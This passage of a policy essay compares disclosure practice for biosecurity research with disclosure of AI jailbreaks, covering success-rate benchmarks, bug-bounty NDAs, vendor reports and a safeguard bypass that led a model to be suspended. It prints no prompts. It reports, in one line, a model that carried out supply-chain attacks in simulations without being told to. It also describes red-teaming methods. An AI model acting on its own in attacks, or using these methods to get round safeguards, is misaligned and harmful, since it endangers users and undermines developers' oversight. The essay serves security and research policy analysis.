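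By that December, experiments in mice had shown that the stockpiled antitoxin protected against the toxin, and tests in nerve cells gave the same result, as NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported. The CDC and the University of Wisconsin published the full study in June 2015. They found that type A and type B antitoxins together completely blocked the strain's two toxins, and the stockpiled product contains both antitoxins. The new toxin was genetically a hybrid of types A and F, as Johnson had suspected.

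Susan Maslanka, the study's first author, suggested that its result conflicted with the original because the older military antitoxin Arnon's team had used may have been weaker. She called this "just my guess" in CIDRAP's *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought*.

Later work slightly complicates this reassuring result. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, reported that existing antitoxins neutralise the new toxin, but much less efficiently than they neutralise the standard types. A 2019 study, *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, concluded that the toxin is a hybrid and labelled it HA. Type A antitoxin neutralises it, but only one of the antibodies that bind to one part of it also recognised any of the seven standard types, binding weakly to a subtype of F. Arnon's team had therefore found something unusual, but they were wrong that no existing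 treatment worked, which was the justification for the secrecy.

### Whether withholding the sequence caused the delay

Arnon withheld both the strain and the sequence, but the CDC's long wait was for the strain. That wait began two years before the papers appeared, and publishing the sequence in October 2013 would not have undone it. Once the CDC had the strain, it needed less than a year.

The missing sequence mattered more to other laboratories. Johnson told NPR that his laboratory could have used the gene to produce the toxin and study it directly. Comparing the sequence with known toxins would also have shown the hybrid structure, which would probably have led someone to try type A antitoxin soon after publication. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that the secrecy severely limited how many groups could work on countermeasures. They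 conclude that too much caution about an information hazard can make the risk harder to assess.

The secrecy was also partly self-sustaining. The journal agreed to withhold the sequence because no antitoxin worked, but the scientists best placed to test that claim needed material Arnon was withholding. The secrecy ended only when scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, fourteen months after the original papers. They did so because they knew of the CDC's early results. Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, noted that scientists had to determine the genome a second time to make it available.

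Keim still thought the redaction had been a good solution and that Arnon's team had acted responsibly in raising the alarm, but he objected to how they had handled access. He said the team could have given other laboratories the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and shared the sequence with them under confidential agreements. He called it unethical to hold up competitors "for personal, professional or commercial motives". To prevent that, he suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date for its release. The California department replied that it rarely dealt with discoveries of this kind and had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat.

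A gap in US law made confidential sharing harder to organise. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the government vets laboratories that want to hold dangerous organisms and toxins, and other researchers eventually received the bacterial strain by that route. But the program's rules cover physical possession of an agent and not access to its genetic sequence, as Judd (2026) notes, so there was no official process for deciding whether an approved laboratory should see the sequence.

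Arnon had reason to worry about leaks, since anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law. He told the editors that his team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its hard drives. These precautions protected the data from hackers, but they also show why Casadevall and colleagues had asked how the data would be preserved.

### How the IBBIS scheme works

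Twelve years later, in October 2025, *Science* published a study of artificial intelligence and DNA synthesis that provided a route to its withheld data, which the botulinum papers had not done. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues, led from Microsoft, found in computer tests that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening software did not recognise.

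The team began the project in late 2023 and spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policy-makers to develop and distribute fixes. It published only after companies had widely adopted the fixes. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, describes this as a practice taken from computer security.

The fixes did not settle what the paper should contain, because its methods could still help someone look for new gaps. The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full publication so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. The team decided to publish the paper and place the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS),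 a nonprofit organisation. A researcher who wants them goes through four steps:

1. The researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their affiliation and what they intend to do with the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. It is meant to approve only legitimate scientists doing relevant research.
3. An approved applicant signs an agreement on how they will use the material, including a promise not to disclose it.
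4. IBBIS then releases the material. It sorts its holdings into tiers by the harm they could do, from low-risk summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the most important software.

IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, and a trusted organisation would take over the scheme if IBBIS could no longer run it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and for running the scheme indefinitely.

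These arrangements deal with most of the questions that Casadevall and colleagues raised in 2013. The biggest change is that an IBBIS committee decides who may check Microsoft's findings, whereas Arnon decided whether to help scientists who doubted his. The arrangements are weakest on when the secrecy ends. Keim had suggested a clause requiring eventual release, but under this scheme someone must first decide that the risk has subsided, so material could stay restricted for a long time if nobody makes that decision.

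Horvitz writes that the scheme lets other scientists replicate and extend the work, but he reports no completed replication. He also does not say how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused or how long a decision takes. His account shows that a company, a nonprofit and a leading journal could agree on such a system, which nobody managed in 2012. It does not show whether the system is fast and fair enough for people who need the data.

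This case was also easier than H5N1. The companies that most needed the details had already received them during the confidential phase, so few defenders needed urgent help from the committee. Horvitz does not explain how the scheme handles export controls for applicants abroad.

The SBRC, a consortium founded in 2024, coordinates the response when someone finds a weakness in DNA-screening software. These weaknesses often affect several companies' tools at once, because the tools rely on the same biological knowledge and public databases (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, 2026). A researcher who told only one company would leave the others exposed. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter) proposes controlling who can use the design tools, which would limit misuse whatever the papers about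 them contained.

### Publication policy in 2025 and 2026

Government policy offers authors and editors little help in deciding what to publish. The US policies of 2012 and 2014 applied to government-funded research, and only to seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins. If an agency found that a project posed a risk, it had to agree on a plan with the researcher or institution. According to the National Academies, the plan could cover what was published and when, and possibly who would receive the results. The main penalty for ignoring the policies was possible loss of federal funding.

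A broader US policy, issued in 2024, never took effect as planned. Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, superseded it, and the government was still working on a replacement on 28 July 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*). Even the 2024 policy covered only federally funded research, so it would not have applied to studies that companies fund themselves.

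International rules leave similar gaps. The European Union's 2021 export regulation, which replaced the rules that the Dutch government had applied to Fouchier, is binding but covers exports and provides little oversight of research inside laboratories. The WHO's 2022 guidance covers the life sciences broadly, but countries are free to ignore it. Zhang proposes a national programme that would combine such measures, but puts its publication safeguards last, after at least three years. The review is one author's synthesis, and Zhang rates the evidence for those safeguards among the weakest it considers.

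Authors and journals usually decide what to withhold. Only a minority of life-science journals have written policies for assessing dual-use risks, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021). Journals have mostly published disputed papers in full, including those on the 1918 flu virus and on the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. *Nature* had six papers in 2015 and 2016 that seemed to need a technical risk assessment, and it rejected none because of the risk. *Science*, however, accepted the IBBIS scheme, which Horvitz believes is the first that a leading journal has formally endorsed. How a manuscript is handled could therefore depend on where its authors send it.

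In 2014 Casadevall, a journal editor, told NPR that journals were handling such papers case by case and lacked the expertise to do it well. He and several other editors wanted a national board to assess papers and recommend what to publish. Casadevall said that even with such a board, it would be unclear how scientists who needed the withheld information could get it.

Preprints, papers posted online before journal review, further weaken the journals' role. Once the full details are online, an editor cannot remove them from circulation. Musunuri and colleagues conclude that researchers doing risky work must take more responsibility for consulting experts before posting.

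### Starting early and checking the danger first

Timing helps explain why these redactions went ahead when the one proposed for the flu papers failed. Nobody asked Fouchier to leave anything out until he had submitted his manuscript. Arnon raised the problem before publication, and the Microsoft team had about two years to prepare. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire, because a public argument over release draws attention to the work, and people with bad intentions can learn which approaches experts fear most. An early decision avoids most of that publicity and leaves time to find someone who can hold the data.

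Giving approved scientists access to withheld data restores some independent checking, but not all of it. Under the IBBIS scheme, a scientist who finds an error may be unable to show other readers the evidence, because they promised not to disclose the restricted material. Most readers must trust a few approved checkers. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how bad the worst outcome could be. For the botulinum toxin, Lewis and colleagues thought the worst case was a new terrorist weapon, not a global catastrophe, and that faster risk assessment might have justified at least limited disclosure. They would set a higher bar for disclosing work that could help someone make vaccine-resistant smallpox.

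The botulinum case also suggests that authors should have the danger checked before deciding what to withhold. If Arnon had sent the strain when the CDC first asked, the agency would probably have had its answer before the papers appeared, and the journal might have had no reason to leave the sequence out.

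## The case for publishing enough to reproduce the result

The first argument for publishing a jailbreak's technique and exact prompts (levels 4 and 5) is that a claim nobody can check may be wrong. For example, Arnon's team announced that no available antitoxin worked against its new botulinum toxin, and more than a year passed before outsiders could show otherwise. Supporters of publication also argue that developers repair faults faster under public pressure, that attackers probably know the method already, that secrecy protects reputations, and that defenders outside the company need the details. Most of these arguments come from an older dispute over software flaws.

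### The full-disclosure movement

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a security flaw told the vendor quietly. After 1988 many reported to CERT, a clearinghouse that verified flaws, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix existed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in his newsletter that vendors had no reason to hurry because CERT would not publish without a fix, so many flaws went unrepaired for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. Frustration with this system led to "full disclosure", the practice of publishing all the details of a flaw.

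Schneier was answering a Microsoft security manager, Scott Culp, who had called the practice "information anarchy". He argued that partial disclosure gives vendors an excuse to dismiss a flaw. They can deny that it is real if the report is vague, or call it theoretical if the report explains it without example code. Intel called a flaw in its video encryption theoretical in 2001, after Niels Ferguson found it but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Customers then had to trust either Ferguson or Intel. Schneier added that working code is the only way to verify that a vendor has fixed a flaw.

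Researchers can also exploit vagueness. At a 2006 security conference, two of them showed a video of an attack on an Apple laptop. In *Faux Disclosure*, Schneier (2006) recommended an essay that used that phrase for disclosing a flaw "without really disclosing it". A red-team report that only announces a universal jailbreak similarly leaves readers without the detail they need to reproduce it.

However, Schneier's version of full disclosure had limits. He wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when the flaws were hard to fix and exploiting them would cause serious harm. He defended demonstration code, but thought distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible and possibly criminal. A working jailbreak prompt is both a demonstration and an easy-to-use attack tool, because anyone who can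 copy text can use it. His reasoning therefore supports level 4 more clearly than level 5.

### Whether published success rates hold up

Jailbreak papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the method worked. The 2024 StrongREJECT benchmark cast doubt on these figures by scoring how specific and convincing each answer was, not just whether the model refused. Later re-tests have mostly added to that doubt.

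Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, tested ten published jailbreak methods on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. For each of 200 questions, they listed the facts and steps an attacker would need and scored each answer by how many of these it contained. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 90% for some of the methods, but the best of the ten scored only about 30%. The two figures measure different things, since *GuidedBench* counted an answer with half of the listed points as half a success. But a reader who took "90%" to mean that nine requests in ten produced useful help would have been misled.

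In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used harmless questions with known answers so that they wouldn't need experts to grade harmful answers. They made models refuse to do mathematics or answer biology questions, applied eight jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers were right. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right, but gets only 40% of the questions it answers right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, but others that got past the refusals just as well reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%.

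That result may not apply to current systems. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the average loss was 33.1% in a weaker Anthropic model and 7.7% in a much stronger one.

How testers define success can change the result more than the choice of method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of attack on three small models, with 50 requests each. One kind succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. When another AI model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the same attack succeeded in 4 of 150. Of 50 answers the team checked from one model, 31 merely restated the request. The team had adapted the attacks to its own equipment, so these figures do not replicate the original papers' scores. It also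 had no independent human labels to show how often each judge was wrong.

The number of tries matters too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a new method that scored 89% against a rival's 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each request and succeeded if the answer chosen by a scoring model passed, while the rival had one try. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The gap between the two scores therefore does not show which method was better.

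Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, which had allowed each method about 50 tries but had asked the plain questions, with no jailbreak, only once. When Chouldechova's team asked one model each plain question 50 times, 83% of the questions succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model, and many others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

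Because Chu and colleagues had published their test questions, Chouldechova's team could check them, and found another fault. Of ten questions meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, the team judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on such questions is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

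The main counter-evidence is *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks and run each under conditions as close as possible to those in the original paper. On average, the success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, although individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. The procedure slightly favored high scores, because a rebuilt attack that fell more than ten points short got an extra round of repairs, while one that scored too high did not. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers often invent or badly miscount their results.

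When someone repeats the same test, published jailbreaks mostly get the scores their papers report. Other studies dispute whether a high score means the model gave useful help or that one method is better than another. The claim that uncheckable findings are often wrong therefore holds much more for the conclusions people draw from the scores than for the scores themselves.

This distinction affects how much detail a report needs. Chouldechova and colleagues could spot the uneven number of tries from a description of the test design (level 2), and they found the weak questions in a list that contained no jailbreaks. But they found that papers often define success ambiguously and omit its calculation from the accompanying code. Authors could correct both faults without helping an attacker.

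Repeating an attack requires more than a written description. Fang and colleagues compared versions of five attacks rebuilt from the papers alone with versions rebuilt from the papers and their code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the original papers reported an average of 77.0%. Someone who checks a result using only the written description may therefore wrongly conclude that the authors exaggerated.

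Readers need the answers themselves to check how someone graded them, which puts this check at level 5. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six grading methods on the same human-labelled data and finds that some agree with people better than others, with StrongREJECT still among the good ones. Researchers who use harmless questions, as Nikolić and colleagues did with a mathematics test, can publish the answers in full, but they still need to describe the jailbreak.

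### The criticism of Anthropic's espionage report

Developers' own reports can be just as hard to check. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations in a largely automated attack. Security specialists complained that the report contained almost nothing they could verify or use.

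Critics of Anthropic's cyberattack report mainly objected that it lacked "indicators of compromise", traces such as the attackers' tools and the computers they worked from. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish these so that other organisations can check whether the same people attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, told CyberScoop that the report had none and that the techniques it described were all "off-the-shelf". A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

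Some critics doubted that AI agents could do what Anthropic described. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* notes that only a few of the dozens of attempts succeeded and that the lack of detail made the company's claims hard to evaluate. In later simulations by UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without being told to. Those results make the doubts about capability seem outdated, but they cannot show what happened in September 2025.

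Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately. This helps the organisations that received them, but other companies still cannot search their own records for the same attackers. SC Media argued for patience, because victims may need to finish their own investigations before speaking and governments coordinate before they blame another state. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques and campaigns, later added an entry on the operation, but the entry is not independent confirmation.

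Anthropic has made a similar division. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes case studies and says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

The missing details were evidence about the attackers, and publishing them would not have taught anyone to get past Claude's safeguards. The episode is a good argument for releasing evidence that defenders can use, but a weak one for releasing prompts.

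### Whether publicity speeds repairs

There is some statistical evidence that vendors repair faults faster under public pressure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied software flaws recorded by CERT and the security site SecurityFocus in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

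The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted how long the flaws in Arora and colleagues' data had gone unpatched and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds repairs. A simple plot can mislead in either direction. Arora and colleagues found that vendors fix severe flaws faster, so if researchers tended to report the worst ones privately, private reporting would look more effective than it was. The data date from 2001 to 2003 and concern ordinary software. They make it plausible that AI developers would respond to publicity, but do not show by how much.

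*"Faux" Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) raised a more basic objection from within computer security, arguing that vendors act because of the threat of full disclosure and its likely effect on customers. If so, a researcher can get a flaw fixed without first publishing the method. CERT had already moved in this direction by giving vendors 45 days before publishing "whether a fix is available or not", as Linux Today's *Smart Partner* reported.

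Schneier largely accepted the point. In a 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, he called advance notice a good idea, but "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". A developer that expects every researcher to stay silent indefinitely has little to fear from waiting. The confidentiality terms in some AI companies' reward programmes remove the threat of disclosure by researchers who sign them. Public pressure is therefore a reason to let researchers publish after a deadline, and to make sure developers believe they will, but not a reason to publish on the first day.

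### What attackers know and whom secrecy protects

Supporters of full disclosure point out that the researcher who announces a flaw may not have been the first to find it. Attackers sometimes pass a flaw around for months before the vendor hears of it. In that case, secrecy keeps only the defenders ignorant. This argument has some force for jailbreaks, because FAR.AI found that every weakness in its tests belonged to a known class of attack.

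But knowing that a kind of attack exists is different from having a working one. Schneier himself wrote that danger rises "by orders of magnitude" once someone builds an automatic tool, because unskilled people can then use it. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* sympathises with full disclosure but tells supporters of the practice to admit that it helps unskilled attackers.

AI has also made published attacks easier to reproduce from a description. Fang and colleagues' agents took 28 minutes on average to turn a paper into a working attack. This makes independent checking easier, but it also means that withholding the exact prompts gives less protection if the report fully explains the technique.

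Schneier wrote in a 2007 essay that a flaw mostly harms users, so the vendor treats it as a public-relations problem. In *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure* (2011), he added that vendors hate disclosure because it brings bad press and forces them to spend money on repairs. AI companies that ask for silence may have the same motives.

Researchers also have reputations to build. Schneier complained about companies that published flaws to sell their own security products, although he noted that a selfish motive does not make the information bad. Publishing enough detail for an independent check protects readers by making it harder for the company to dismiss a real jailbreak or for the researcher to exaggerate a minor one.

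### Defenders without privileged access

A private report reaches only the developer of the affected system, but rival developers, academic groups and firms that sell security tools also build defences. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, call for coordination on AI flaws that transfer from one system to another. According to Feffer and colleagues, Anthropic intended its public dataset of red-team attacks to help people test other models.

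Fang and colleagues' results show why these defenders might want the attacks themselves. The team ran its 30 rebuilt attacks against ten models. On the model that did best overall, the attacks succeeded only 9% of the time on average and half of them never worked, but one worked 82% of the time. A defender who knew only the average, or who tested with a few familiar attacks, could easily have missed that weakness.

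Critics usually object that these defenders could receive the method in confidence, and that a few vetted reviewers could reproduce the result for everyone else. This seems better than printing the prompts when a jailbreak gives access to weapons advice. The IBBIS scheme is a possible template.

A developer that chooses its own reviewers could leave out its critics, as Arnon did with the botulinum data. Letting an independent coordinator choose them can also create a group of insiders. In 2001 CERT told paying subscribers about flaws before it told the public, and Schneier warned that a privileged group "in the know" brings problems of its own.

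Open publication lets anyone decide to act as a critic. Chouldechova and colleagues could examine Chu's questions because anyone could download them. Vetted review could preserve some of this openness if the reviewing body accepted applications from sceptics and had to give reasons for refusing them.

Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise outside testers legal protection, so that people can examine public systems without an invitation. They also want flaw reports to make problems easy for developers to reproduce. With that protection, an outsider who read a public report that left out the method would be free to test its claim, but would first have to find the jailbreak again.

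## The case for telling only developers and governments

Supporters of confidential reporting want to make attackers do more work. If only the developer and a few government bodies learn how a jailbreak works, everyone else has to discover it independently, and the developer can use that time to fix the vulnerability.

Secrecy makes more sense for a jailbreak than for most software flaws. Someone who reads about a software flaw usually has to write code before they can exploit it, but a published prompt is ready to use. A software company also has to tell its customers about a flaw to persuade them to install the patch, whereas a developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once. Knowing the method beforehand would not help those users protect themselves.

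Even critics of the current rules accept part of this argument. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe, because people could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer fixes it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks.

Some weaknesses may also stay unfixed for a long time. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

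A repair in June 2026 partly supports the case for telling only developers and governments. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and, three days after the model's launch, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The repair took less than three weeks, but the new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. This bypass was narrow, and a universal jailbreak might take longer to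 fix or force the developer to block much more.

Even a general description can be risky, because a sentence naming the faulty safeguard can give an attacker a starting point. Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes build a software exploit from a public vulnerability report, or from the patch alone. Its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks therefore rates a technique as less of a threat while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

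Private testing has produced some results. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how developers combined in-house testing, paid bounties and pre-release tests by British and American government institutes. By January 2026, red-teamers had made 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although they found narrower ones. We cannot tell from these figures how much the bounties contributed, or whether keeping the findings confidential made any difference.

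### What the programmes allow

Terms vary widely between developers, and even within one company. The table compares the main channels, based on the companies' announcements and the account by Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Channel | Who can report | Top reward | What the reporter may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nothing without OpenAI's consent |
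| Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Invited researchers | $25,000 in May 2025 | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | None | The finding, once the researcher has coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's email address for other jailbreaks | Anyone | None stated | Not stated |

OpenAI opened its bounty for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Participants had to find a single prompt that would make the model answer five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without setting off moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) states that a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", but gives no reason for such broad terms. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward, but participants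 still have to sign an NDA.

OpenAI also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty, which it launched in March 2026. It accepts reports of problems such as attackers hijacking a user's AI agent, but OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers to its private campaigns. TechTarget reported that the company had already excluded jailbreaks from its original bug bounty in 2023, on the grounds that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs". OpenAI treats ordinary software flaws much more openly. When outsiders report such a flaw, OpenAI (2025) has a policy of adding it to the CVE list, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

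Anthropic's weapons bounty covers universal jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic (2025) made it invitation-only so that staff could give participants timely feedback. That is a reason to limit the number of participants, but not to require their silence about jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere to report a weapons-related jailbreak safely. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic. The company's general security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but as of May 2026 its rules gave an email address for reporting them and asked for enough detail to replicate them. In the same rules, Anthropic promises researchers a reply within three working days and protection from legal action. It does not make clear whether those promises cover jailbreaks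 sent by email, so a cautious researcher might still hesitate to report one.

The cyber jailbreak programme is much more open. It requires no NDA, and researchers can report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, saying Anthropic needed to show the government that it could handle such reports. Anthropic announced the programme in the same post as Fable 5's return, which fits that explanation. Safety may also be a reason, since nobody can patch a weapon recipe, but that would justify keeping only the model's answers secret.

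Confidential reporting cannot work if the company doesn't read the report. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Google relies instead on reporting tools inside its product. One is a form for legal complaints, on which Google warns users that submitting it does not guarantee any action. SpaceXAI gives an email address for model problems, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply from it.

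### The British advice of September 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have considered how these programmes should work. Their joint project, *From bugs to bypasses*, examines how far methods from computer security can help with AI safeguards. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the agencies drew on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging a public red-teaming contest, and on the NCSC's research.

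They broadly welcomed the new bounty programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought such programmes could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage researchers to report problems responsibly. But they warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer. A developer should first have mature security practices, or it may mishandle the reports it receives.

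They advised developers to define what counts as success, to find and deal with weaknesses themselves before inviting outsiders, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique ID. Reproducing a jailbreak requires the exact prompt, so this advice supports sending full detail to the developer.

The agencies gave much less advice about what the public should see. The title of Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* could mislead, because the agencies endorsed programmes through which outsiders report jailbreaks to developers. They left open how public those programmes should be, how to judge severity, and how companies should cooperate on attacks that work against several models. The advice therefore doesn't clearly support either OpenAI's NDA or its critics.

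Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security whom Rowe quotes, was more worried about publication. He warned that generative AI can quickly turn published demonstration code into attack tools, which shortens the time between disclosure and attack. This is a good reason to tell the developer first.

### Objections to developer-run reporting

The NDAs have no end date. In computer security, researchers traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months and could warn affected parties privately in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies have copied a newer, more restrictive kind of bug bounty. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it might not pay them.

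Strict terms may also drive researchers away. Some jailbreakers already publish on X instead of joining a bounty, and one commenter on OpenAI's programme called an NDA "a lot to ask". A few comments are not enough to tell how many good testers refuse to take part, but every researcher who refuses and posts a working prompt defeats the purpose of the secrecy. Higher rewards might attract some of them, and Anthropic has argued that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if legitimate channels do not pay well.

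A second problem is that the NDAs do not clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs also prevent disclosure to governments. If so, the biology bounties fall short of the policy of telling developers and governments, because a participant is allowed to tell only one developer.

The companies have partly addressed this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about weaknesses. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic also promised to notify governments quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. But in both cases the company decides what to pass on, and the researcher may never learn whether it passed on their finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum's members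 to publish how much they use their agreement.

They also object that developers rate the severity of jailbreaks in their own products, often by unpublished criteria. A company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to rate a jailbreak too low. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that the developers FAR.AI works with listen but dispute how serious the findings are and do not guarantee that they will act. Both have a stake in the matter, but they also know unusually well how companies respond.

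OpenAI publishes its main criterion, which is that a participant wins the full reward by getting answers to all five questions, but it awards smaller prizes for partial success at its own discretion. Anthropic has gone further on cyber jailbreaks by publishing its draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The Fable 5 dispute also shows why a developer might distrust how others grade the severity of a bypass. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration, and that many could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the government's response took the model away from all its users for more than two weeks over a bypass that gave attackers almost no extra help. But Anthropic was judging its own product while it was off the market, and its post leaves out the details others would need to repeat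 the comparison.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a record that the company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this explains any particular company's failure to reply. If they are right, a more welcoming reporting channel would not be enough, and developers would need some outside pressure to reply.

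### A narrower agreement

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an agreement that would still keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but would let researchers describe their work "at a high level" once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period had passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. On the five-level scale, this would keep level 5 secret and allow publication of levels 1 and 2, and probably level 3. Level 4 is unclear because a description of the specific technique is neither a full prompt nor a high-level account, so an agreement would have to specify whether researchers could publish it.

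Developers already publish accounts of this kind when it suits them. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 explained what the bypass had achieved, which other models could do the same and how well the new classifier worked, without printing the prompts. A participant in Anthropic's weapons bounty would need the company's permission to publish the equivalent. Another precedent is a note by Cullen, published by CERT in April 2025, on two jailbreaks that affected several vendors' services. The note credited the people who had reported them and said that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak.

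The strongest evidence for a time limit is how Anthropic handles flaws it finds in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time allowed before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. If a maintainer does not respond, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days before sharing full technical details.

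Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. AI can now help write fixes, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so secrecy protects users for less time. Both reasons apply to some extent to jailbreaks, which AI tools can also search for. A company that gives other firms 30 or 45 days will struggle to justify asking researchers to stay silent about its own weaknesses forever.

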